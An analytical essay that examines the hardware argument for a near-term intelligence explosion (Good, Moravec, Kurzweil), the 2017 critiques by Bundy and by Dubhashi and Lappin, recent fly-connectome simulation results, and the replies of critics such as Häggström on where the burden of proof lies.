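# Does the growth of computing power make a near-term intelligence explosion likely? The 2017 critiques and the evidence since

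## What is an intelligence explosion, and why was it tied to computing power?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain. AI systems would design better AI systems, which would design still better ones, and human designers would soon no longer be involved. The statistician I. J. Good described the process in 1965. Later writers often call it "the singularity", a looser term for the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and an explosion follows. From the late 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted when human-level AI would arrive by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware. Alan Bundy, Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin attacked this hardware argument in 2017.

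### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the reasoning that follows from this definition:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than any human.
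3. So it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans can design.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". These steps don't mention chip speeds. They require only a machine that is good at designing machines, which could in principle repeat the cycle on the same hardware by finding better methods. Good also didn't expect speed alone to produce the first ultraintelligent machine. In his abstract, he wrote that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. Chalmers reports that Good predicted such a machine by 2000.

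The steps imply a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines, but not how fast or how far intelligence would rise. Suppose one could score intelligence, and the machines scored 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine would be better than its designer, but none would reach 120. For an explosion to occur, the gains must not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, and the generations must not take too long.

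Chalmers describes a second idea, the speed explosion, which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that human-level AI systems take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would intervene before speeds became infinite. Chalmers notes that neither explosion implies the other, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse. But the two ideas reinforce each other, which is one reason people came to discuss intelligence explosions in terms of chips.

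A more mundane reason, probably just as important, is that people who wanted to predict a date needed a trend to extrapolate, and computer hardware had one. Good's reasoning begins once an ultraintelligent machine exists, so it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

### Computing power and Moore's Law

Computing power here means the number of arithmetic operations a machine can perform per second. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec measures it in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), where one instruction is a task like adding two ten-digit numbers. Robotics researchers of the 1970s and 1980s had about 1 MIPS.

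An algorithm is the procedure that a machine follows in using those operations. Suppose a machine has to find a name in an alphabetical directory of a million names. One algorithm reads the entries in order, which may take a million looks. Another opens the directory in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats with the remaining half, which takes about twenty looks. A slow computer with the second algorithm will beat a computer a thousand times faster with the first.

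The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of a narrow system, one that does well at only one kind of task. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that its special chips gave it the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS at chess, but that it had only about 1,000 for anything else. Kasparov had general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, so he could also learn a new card game or plan a holiday.

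Moore's Law, named after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, instead tracked calculations per second per thousand dollars, which is closer to what a buyer of computing power cares about. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that this figure had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Transistor chips were the latest of five technologies along that curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and another technology, perhaps three-dimensional circuits, to continue the trend. So the end of Moore's Law would not refute him unless computing power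 per dollar also stopped growing.

### The hardware argument

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil laid the argument out quite as baldly as this, but its skeleton is:

1. The human brain does work equivalent to some number of operations per second: about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) on Moravec's estimate, about 10¹⁶ on Kurzweil's.
2. The computing power that a given sum buys doubles every one to two years and will keep doubling, so an affordable machine will reach the brain's number within a few decades.
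3. A machine that performs as many operations per second as a human brain will be as intelligent as a human.
4. Computing power will go on doubling after that, and machines of human-level intelligence can work on the design of their successors.
5. Therefore human-level AI will arrive within a few decades, and superintelligence soon afterwards.

Premise 4 introduces Good's loop. The first three premises give a reason to expect the first such machine and a rough date for it, both of which Good had left open.

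To estimate the computing power in premise 1, Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and robotics researchers had written vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

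Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) gives two figures: 10¹⁶ for a machine that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and 10¹⁹ for one that simulates every neuron and connection in detail. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate of 10¹³, which he based on neuron counts. These two men's estimates alone span a factor of a million.

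Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of that estimate and played roughly as well as Kasparov, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nobody had measured that fraction independently. If Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the hardware, a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

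Uncertainty about the brain changes the forecast surprisingly little. According to Moravec, individual AI and robotics programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, or 5 × 10⁸ operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ requires a 200,000-fold increase, which takes a little under 18 doublings (log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6). He put the computer industry's doubling time at two years in the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s, and 12 months in the late 1990s. The table applies each doubling time to each brain estimate. It treats Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations as the same unit, which is only roughly right.

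| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings from 500 MIPS | Date if doubling takes 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, region by region) | 24.3 | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, every connection) | 34.2 | 2032 | 2049 | 2066 |

Moravec wrote that home computers would have the power of a brain before 2030. Kurzweil's appendix projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. The hundredfold gap between their main estimates of the brain's computing power amounts to fewer than seven doublings, which would take between seven and thirteen years. If exponential growth continues, even a large error in the estimate changes the forecast date relatively little.

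Kurzweil had a theory of why the growth would continue. In the appendix he assumes that computing power V is proportional to the world's knowledge W of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because people design computers with computers. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, with k a constant, so knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. Machines help to make better machines in this feedback loop, but computing power stays finite at every date. It would reach infinity at a definite time if the feedback were stronger, for instance if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its own square. Kurzweil considered that case and doubted it, since matter and energy appear to be finite. The model's proportionalities are assumptions, and they would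 fail if each further improvement in chips took more research than the last.

### From operations per second to intelligence

Premises 1 and 2 concern quantities, so one can argue about them with data. Premise 3 is a different kind of claim, that equal operations per second mean equal intelligence. If the brain estimate is a thousand times too low, human-level AI comes ten doublings later. But if premise 3 is false, the table shows only when the hardware will arrive, not when human-level AI will. The directory example suggests why someone might doubt premise 3, since two machines of equal speed can differ enormously in what they get done.

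Moravec came closest to asserting it, holding that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He cited robot vision, where 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track complex grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He blamed the field's slow start on a lack of computing power. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because a growing number of research groups had to share tight budgets. Once programs got more power, machines began to read print, recognise speech and drive long distances.

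That is decent evidence that a shortage of computing power held AI back, but much weaker evidence that nothing else did. People still had to write the programs, and by Moravec's own account they moved from hand-crafted code to systems that learn from examples. His 10¹⁴ figure also assumes "very efficient programs", so premise 1 already treats part of the software problem as solved. And he expected the largest supercomputers to have more than enough power for a human mind within about a decade of 1998. If operations per second were enough, someone rich enough could then have had human-level AI twenty years before everyone else. Moravec answered that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what a person can do. That may be true, but he was assuming that the programs would have been ready.

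Kurzweil did not accept premise 3 as stated. He wrote in 2001 that hardware with the brain's capacity is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and that the organisation and content of the system matter as well. He proposed instead to reverse engineer the brain by scanning it, working out the methods it uses, and running them on the new machines. The scanning could begin with a frozen brain, one very thin slice at a time. Later, robots the size of blood cells would scan a living brain from inside its capillaries. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) claimed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. His version of the argument therefore depends on exponential trends in both chips and neuroscience.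 It also requires researchers to understand what the brain's connections do, which neither trend guarantees, even if scanning reveals every connection.

Chalmers took Good's loop seriously but rejected the extrapolation. He thought that software was the biggest bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought a case for superintelligence within centuries was worth taking seriously.

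Kurzweil predicted human-level AI at the end of the 2020s. His best-known date, 2045, is when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing, according to his questions and answers accompanying *The Singularity Is Near*. The research group AI Impacts, in its review *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why a profound disruption should wait for that particular multiple when the events he predicts for the early 2030s would seem disruptive enough. The objection looks right, because an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly machines can redesign themselves, and one can infer little about that speed from the total amount of hardware.

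In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects an AI to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. He also still expects the Singularity around 2045, and he now uses the term to mean the merger of human brains with AI through layers of virtual neurons in remote computers. He expects self-improving AI, the idea that goes back to Good, in the 2030s.

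## What did Bundy, Dubhashi and Lappin argue in 2017?

In February 2017, *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computer scientists, published two opinion pieces against the idea that a singularity was near. Bundy, who wrote *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), was a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh and had worked in AI since the early 1970s. Dubhashi and Lappin, who wrote *AI Dangers* (2017), both worked in Sweden, Dubhashi as a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology and Lappin as a professor in Gothenburg's department of philosophy and linguistics. All three were reacting to public warnings about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and journalists had turned a sober open letter of January 2015, on research into safe and beneficial AI, into doomsday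 stories.

Bundy, Dubhashi and Lappin agree that faster hardware is not enough for general intelligence, and they conclude that superhuman AI is remote. These are different claims, so their arguments depend heavily on how they get from the first to the second.

### Bundy's case

Bundy calls the concept of the singularity ill conceived. Laid out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. Progress in AI depends on new algorithms, and on the concepts behind them, as well as on speed and memory. So Moore's Law does not lead inevitably to a singularity.
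2. Intelligence has many dimensions. It is not a single scale along which AI is overtaking one species after another.
3. Successful AI systems are expert in a very narrow area and useless outside it.
4. Bundling narrow systems together would not produce general intelligence.
5. General intelligence requires common sense, which researchers do not know how to program.
6. Earlier waves of excitement about AI failed to deliver general intelligence, and nothing suggests that this one will do better.
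7. So general AI is not in prospect, and AI will develop as a growing collection of specialised machines.

Bundy spends two sentences on the need for algorithms, which Kurzweil had already accepted. He also misreads 2045 as Kurzweil's date for machines to rival human speed and memory, which Kurzweil expected in the 2020s. His argument relies more on the claim about dimensions, which he takes from the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, because he thinks the idea of a singularity assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

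Bundy supports his claim that AI systems are narrow with four famous examples. Deep Blue played chess but could not move its own pieces. Tartan Racing, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, built a car that won a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles but could only drive. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go player Lee Sedol by four games to one.

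Two of Bundy's dates are wrong, though neither affects his argument. Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov in May 1997; in 1996 it won a game but lost the match. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, but the printed text of *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* puts the match in October 2015, when AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. The manuscript Bundy finished in June 2016 gives the correct month, so that error was introduced later.

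Bundy knew that IBM was adapting Watson to medicine and other fields, and that DeepMind had used similar techniques for other board games, but he argues that each new application is another narrow system. That describes the systems fairly, but a learning method that produces good players of several games is broader than any one of those players. Someone interested in the methods could have read the same evidence more optimistically.

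Bundy also considers a "Big Switch", a program that passes each task to the right specialist program. Suppose someone asks such a system to drive a child to a chess club, explain the openings on the way, and adjust the lesson when the child gets carsick. No specialist covers that job, and the switch, as Bundy describes it, can't combine several kinds of thinking at once as people routinely do. He bases his discussion of common sense on a 2015 review by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two well-known critics of AI hype. He reports from it that reasoning about time, space and other agents had improved but that many intractable problems remained.

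The appeal to past hype is partly personal. In an interview with Astarte (2020), *Professor Alan Bundy CBE*, Bundy recalled that his department at Edinburgh shrank from six permanent staff to four in the 1970s after the Lighthill Report, a harsh official review of British AI research. Sixty years without general AI is evidence that the problem is hard. But Moravec blamed the early disappointments on a lack of computing power. If he was right, the early failures are a poor guide to what happens once programs have vastly more of it. The two sides disagree partly about whether computing power was the main thing missing.

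Bundy uses an analogy from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden to explain what he expects AI to become. Engineers understand how birds fly and could build ever more accurate artificial birds, but the cost would keep rising, and aeroplanes and helicopters already do the job. Similarly, he expects "a zoo of highly diverse AI machines", each as intelligent as its task requires. He thinks their areas of competence will widen but the gaps between them will never close, even once scientists understand human cognition. His argument holds if building many specialised machines costs less than building one general machine, but he offers no figures to show that it does.

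### Dubhashi and Lappin's case

Dubhashi and Lappin are more concerned with the AI methods of their day. Their main steps are:

1. Moore's Law describes hardware, and physics will eventually stop it.
2. Exponential growth in hardware is no reason to expect exponential growth in AI, which advances in irregular and often unexpected spurts.
3. Recent advances have nearly all required large amounts of labelled data, and all of them have been in specialised tasks.
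4. None of the systems behind those advances improves itself in the way that Good imagined.
5. Copying the brain offers no short cut, because a map of its wiring would not be enough to reproduce human thought.
6. So the probability of a singularity in the foreseeable future is "exceedingly small".

The argument from physical limits is weaker than it looks, because a limit matters only if chips reach it before they are powerful enough for general AI, and Dubhashi and Lappin do not say where the limit lies. Kurzweil's forecast also did not depend on Moore's Law lasting.

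Dubhashi and Lappin's main objection is that AI has no exponential curve like the one for chips. They think the hardware argument's supporters see the curve for chips and assume that AI will follow a similar one. The recent gains in AI came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Almost all these gains were in supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph labelled "cat". Most of the world's data has no labels. The deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had made the same points in 2015, adding that major progress would require combining what networks learn with complex reasoning. Dubhashi and Lappin quote them to show that the field's leaders thought something important was missing.

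In the same passage they concede that faster processors and larger datasets had been "the driving force" behind deep learning's advances in the preceding years. They disagree with the enthusiasts about how much further progress more computing power would bring.

They also discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its strategy to increase a numerical reward. DeepMind had combined it with deep learning to play Atari video games and Go. Dubhashi and Lappin think it is the most suitable framework for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips becomes so capable that it turns everything, including people, into material for more. But they call the technique "thoroughly primitive" for complex tasks, and say that DeepMind's scientists and the roboticist Murray Shanahan share this view.

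Bostrom and the mathematician Olle Häggström had both written books about such dangers. Dubhashi and Lappin reply that much of the case for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility". A superintelligence could appear without contradiction, but so could countless other disasters. They say that before acting on a threat, people need to estimate how likely it is and understand the mechanism behind it. Climate science and gene editing allow people to do this, but in their view AI did not allow either.

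### The 2011 precursor

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves had made much of this argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They called Kurzweil's laws assertions about past trends that will work "until they don't" (quoted in the 2011 blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*). They said that running existing software faster wouldn't be enough, and that writing smarter software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

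AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's article as numbered premises, and in that form the argument is more complete than either of the 2017 pieces. To get the software for human-level AI, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves consider all of these unlikely by 2045, mainly because of what they call the complexity brake, which means that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. They wrote that "we absolutely require a massive acceleration" of brain science to meet Kurzweil's timetable (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*), and they saw no sign of one. The reviewers at AI Impacts consider the claims about slow progress the controversial part, and say that Allen and Greaves do not support them well enough for a reader to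 judge. Knowing that a field has far to go and moves slowly does not show whether it will get there by a given year unless the distance and the speed are in comparable units.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil had written the book partly to answer people who said that Moore's Law would end and that software was "stuck in the mud". He made two substantial replies, both among the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*.

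One of Kurzweil's arguments was that a trend can be regular even when the events behind it are not. The path of a single gas molecule is unpredictable, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. Kurzweil thinks unpredictable technology projects add up to a smooth curve in a similar way. If this applied to AI, it would also answer the later point about irregular spurts. Random variation averages out when there are many independent contributions. With N of them, the variation in the total is around 1/√N of its size, which is less than one part in ten billion for the molecules in a litre of air but about a third for ten major breakthroughs. Chip-making, with its thousands of small improvements, may resemble the gas. It is much less clear that AI does, and in 2011 nobody had a measure of progress towards general intelligence as good as calculations per second per dollar is for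 computing.

The other reply was about the brain's complexity. Picking one target out of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so specifying each of 100 trillion connections separately would take roughly 460 trillion bytes. Yet Kurzweil estimates that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. The brain must therefore contain a great deal of repetition, and he suggests that the cortex consists of about a billion similar pattern recognisers. Learning adds much more information, but AI systems can learn too. The argument counts against the idea that every circuit has its own separate design. It shows less about how long researchers will need to work the design out, because even a short design can be very hard to discover, just as a random twenty-character password takes up only twenty bytes but is practically impossible to guess.

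### What a map of the brain's wiring can do

Dubhashi and Lappin also cite Allen and Greaves for the argument about wiring. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together. Dubhashi and Lappin add two examples. Leading neuroscientists had revolted against the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European programme, and questioned its basic assumptions. Biologists had essentially finished mapping the wiring of a roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in 2006 but still understood little about its simple brain. Dubhashi and Lappin direct this argument at Kurzweil, though their reference list contains nothing by him. In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil had denied wanting to copy a brain without understanding what its parts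 do.

The map of the worm's 302 neurons was less complete in 2006 than Dubhashi and Lappin suggest. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that it had a major gap in the nerve cord and that earlier attempts to complete it rested on unjustified assumptions. But later work on the worm supports Dubhashi and Lappin's main point. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues switched on individual neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals did not travel as models built from the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemical signals outside their synapses (the contact points between neurons), and a wiring diagram does not record these signals.

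In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The team took the connections from a map of the fly's brain, and the only number they could adjust was the strength of a single synapse. They used the model to predict which of 106 cell types, when active, would make the fly extend its proboscis to feed, then tested the predictions on living flies.

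The model predicted that 11 types would work, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it ruled out, 4 worked anyway. Its 95% accuracy slightly overstates its skill, since answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Finding 10 of the 14 effective types with one false alarm is still impressive for a model based on almost nothing except the wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, a taste of sugar activated the feeding neuron in 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when they used the real strengths.

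In 2025, simulations of a whole fly moving its body still used fairly simple neural controllers, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, to a simulated body without training any part of the system. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into nerve signals, and another turned leg signals into steps. The simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources. It reached 18% when the researchers rewired the model so that each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners.

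The comparison with rewired networks matters because behaviour alone proves little. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, note that other researchers have made a simulated fly walk with a worm's wiring by training the links between network and body. In their own simulations, many randomly rewired networks produced a walking rhythm at least as regular as the real network's, but only the real wiring made opposing leg muscles alternate properly. On their measure of coordination, the real wiring scored 0.31 in one fly, where no rewired network scored above 0.15, and 0.17 in another, where none scored above 0.09.

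A wiring map can do more than Dubhashi and Lappin's worm example suggests. They argued that because we have the worm's map and still understand little, a map will not let us reproduce thought. But the fly results show that a model can reproduce some behaviour before anyone has a theory of how it works. They were right that wiring leaves things out. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known functions, and 7 passed outright. Several of the others failed or needed help because the map lacks electrical connections or the brain's ongoing background activity. In the network as mapped, an odour activated 68% of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. A human brain also has roughly half a million times as many neurons as this model, so following a smell in a simulation is a very long way from human cognition.

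The argument from the brain's wiring has a more basic limit. Dubhashi and Lappin themselves remark that AI engineers usually solve tasks without imitating the brain, just as people build jets rather than mechanical birds. If so, slow progress in neuroscience would block one route to general AI but leave the engineering route open.

### Where the authors agree and differ

| Claim | Bundy | Dubhashi and Lappin |
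|---|---|---|
| Computing power alone will not produce general AI | Yes | Yes |
| General AI is possible in principle | Yes | Yes |
| The AI successes of the day were narrow | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI is remote | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence has many dimensions | Yes | Not discussed |
| Past hype is a reason for doubt | Yes | Not discussed |
| Chips will meet physical limits | Not discussed | Yes |
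| Wiring alone does not explain a brain | Not discussed | Yes |
| Existing systems do not improve themselves recursively | Not discussed | Yes |
| Most leading AI researchers agree that superhuman AI is remote | Not discussed | Yes |

Bundy remarks in passing that AI systems are "increasingly self-improving". He probably means only that they learn from experience, since he draws no conclusion about an intelligence explosion from this.

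Bundy also disagrees with Dubhashi and Lappin about which danger deserves attention instead. He worries that people trust narrow systems too much, for instance when a patient has a disease outside a diagnostic program's range. His worst case is a weapons system that launches on a false alarm; early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for missiles. He builds on *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), which lists nearer risks such as software bugs and cyberattacks. Dubhashi and Lappin are most concerned about jobs. They cite estimates that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs in countries like the United States and Sweden within a few decades.

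### From "not sufficient" to "not near"

If affordable hardware becomes powerful enough for general AI in year H, and researchers have the necessary algorithms by year S, general AI becomes possible in whichever year is later. The hardware argument assumes that the algorithms will be ready by the time the hardware is, so it predicts general AI in year H. Bundy, Dubhashi and Lappin rightly object that this assumption is unjustified, but their objection leaves S unknown. If H were 2030 and S were 2028, general AI would become possible in 2030, as the hardware argument predicts, even though computing power alone would not have been enough.

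To conclude that general AI is not near, one has to add something like the following:

- The methods available in 2017 would not have led to general AI even with far more computing power and data.
- Finding the missing methods will take decades.
- Cheaper computing power will not greatly speed up the search for them.

The best evidence Bundy, Dubhashi and Lappin gave was for their claim about existing methods. In 2017, AI systems were narrow, depended on labelled data and lacked common sense, all of which suggested that something was missing. But this evidence was weaker than they thought, because nobody had yet tried those methods with a thousand times the computing power.

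The claim about decades has less support. Bundy cites a record of failed hype cycles. Dubhashi and Lappin say that progress comes in irregular, often unanticipated spurts, but this counts against confident forecasts in either direction. If breakthroughs arrive without warning, it is hard to know that the next few are far away.

More computing power might speed up the search, and neither piece argues otherwise. Researchers could test more ideas, and some ideas may work only at a scale that earlier machines could not reach. H and S would then not be independent, and faster chips would bring both dates forward. The concession about the driving force behind deep learning supports this.

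General AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion, and perhaps an explosion could happen without general AI, so ruling out a near-term explosion takes a further premise. Dubhashi and Lappin observe that no AI system at the time improved itself recursively, which was true but is weak evidence about later systems. Dietterich and Horvitz had given a reason to expect this to last, arguing that a runaway process conflicts with what computer scientists know about the inherent difficulty of learning and reasoning problems. They added that nobody had explored the question formally, and that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. Bundy expected many more programs that are "super-intelligent in a narrow area". If one of those areas were the design of AI systems, Good's loop could begin with a machine that lacks other abilities, such as driving a car or playing chess.

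## What did their critics reply, and who bears the burden of proof?

The critics who replied in 2017 disputed the inference from "more computing power isn't enough" to "superhuman AI is remote". None of them defended the hardware argument.

### Two letters to the editor

Myriam Abramson, a reader in Arlington, Virginia, complained in a letter to *Communications of the ACM* that Bundy had reduced the whole of AI to four systems. Deep Blue, Tartan Racing, Watson and AlphaGo were narrow by design, she wrote, and their narrowness doesn't show that smart machines are no threat. She added that Bundy had left out deep learning's results in vision and speech recognition, which she considered comparable to human performance. She also expected AI to depend less on labelled data because of generative adversarial learning, in which one network produces fakes, such as photographs of people who don't exist,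 and a second tries to tell them from real examples. Each network improves by competing with the other, and nobody has to label the photographs. Abramson thought this would lead towards software capable of self-improvement.

Bundy answered that AI systems are "not just narrowly focused by design" but also because nobody had yet achieved general AI, a goal that still looked distant to him. He had chosen the four systems because people cite them most often as signs of progress. He said Abramson's letter illustrated his main point, that people extrapolate too easily from a spectacular success in one area to success everywhere else.

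Bundy seems right about design. IBM's engineers wanted a chess champion, so Deep Blue is weak evidence about whether they could have built something broader, but any company that knew how to build a general system in 2016 would have had a strong incentive to build one. His choice of examples is less convincing. AI systems become famous by beating champions, and a program that was mediocre at fifty things would not have made the news. So a list of the most famous systems will tend to contain specialists, whatever else researchers are building.

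Abramson's own extrapolation is less well supported. She could imagine general intelligence across communication networks and tens of millions of connected devices, but she gave no reason why connecting narrow systems would make them general. The self-improvement she had in mind is also weaker than Good's, because a network that gets better at faking photographs is improving at its task without designing a better network.

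Martin Smith made a stronger argument in *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*. He accepted what Bundy, Dubhashi and Lappin had said about Moore's Law and narrow systems, but thought computer science "may well be just one conceptual breakthrough away" from general intelligence. He argued that once someone works out the architecture of human-like intelligence, engineers will quickly apply the computing power, sensors, robotics and algorithms they already have. Nobody knows whether the breakthrough will come tomorrow or in ten years, so he thought it wasn't too early to study the consequences.

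This gives computing power a different role from the one it has in the hardware argument. Faster chips might not help researchers find the missing idea sooner, but they could still shorten the time between its discovery and its consequences. If researchers find the idea when computers are barely powerful enough to use it, they would have years to watch weak early versions and prepare. If they find it after further decades of hardware growth, the first working version could be highly capable almost at once.

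Smith gives no reason to think that only one idea is missing rather than five or twenty, and "tomorrow or in 10 years" leaves out the possibility of a hundred years. But he didn't need to show much to support his conclusion. Bundy had written in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* that he believed nothing in human cognition was beyond scientific understanding. So the two men disagreed mainly about timing, and even a modest chance of a breakthrough within a few decades would justify some study.

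### Häggström's two hypotheses

Häggström worked at Chalmers, as Dubhashi did, and the quarrel was partly a local one. In May 2016 Dubhashi and Lappin gave a seminar with the same title as their later article, and spent large parts of it attacking Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Häggström (2017) replied on his blog the following February. He saw no disagreement about whether superintelligence is possible in principle. As he understood it, all three of them thought that intelligence comes from natural processes, and that evolution had probably not come anywhere near the best possible design when it produced the human brain. They disagreed about whether people could build a superintelligence within a century or so. He set out two hypotheses:

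- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not attain it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can attain it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Häggström thought neither hypothesis was obviously more plausible at the outset, so both sides should bear the same burden of proof. He accused Dubhashi and Lappin of putting all of it on H2. He traced the mistake to a crude reading of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false.

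In the standard example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans will prove it. One black swan would also prove the opposite claim, that at least one swan is not white, but failing to find one never quite refutes it. Häggström uses the word "vulgopopperians" for people who treat H1 like the claim that all swans are white, so that doubters would have to build a superintelligence to refute it and everyone could take H1 to be true until they did. He put many climate-change deniers in the same class.

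Häggström then imagined someone with the opposite prejudice, who insists that if H2 is false, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a proof that one can find a superintelligent design only by blindly searching an astronomical number of possibilities. This person concludes that everyone should accept H2 because nobody has found such an obstacle. Häggström considered this argument just as arbitrary as the first, and I think he was right about both.

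The swan example also shows why an unrefuted claim may deserve little confidence. Europeans saw only white swans for centuries, but they had not looked in Western Australia, where Dutch sailors found black ones in 1697. How strongly the sightings supported the claim that all swans are white depended on where people had looked. The sixty years of AI research without general intelligence are limited evidence in the same way, because researchers had worked almost entirely with weak computers.

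Häggström's charge is only partly fair to the published article, because Dubhashi and Lappin did give reasons there for thinking the technology was far off. He was responding mainly to the seminar, where, by his account, they dismissed Kurzweil's brain-scanning proposal after merely mentioning a potential complication, and also to an argument on Facebook, where the double standard is easier to see.

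### The black hole at CERN

Someone in the Facebook discussion asked Dubhashi whether even a small probability of H2 might deserve attention, since human survival could be at stake. Dubhashi replied sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and destroy the world.

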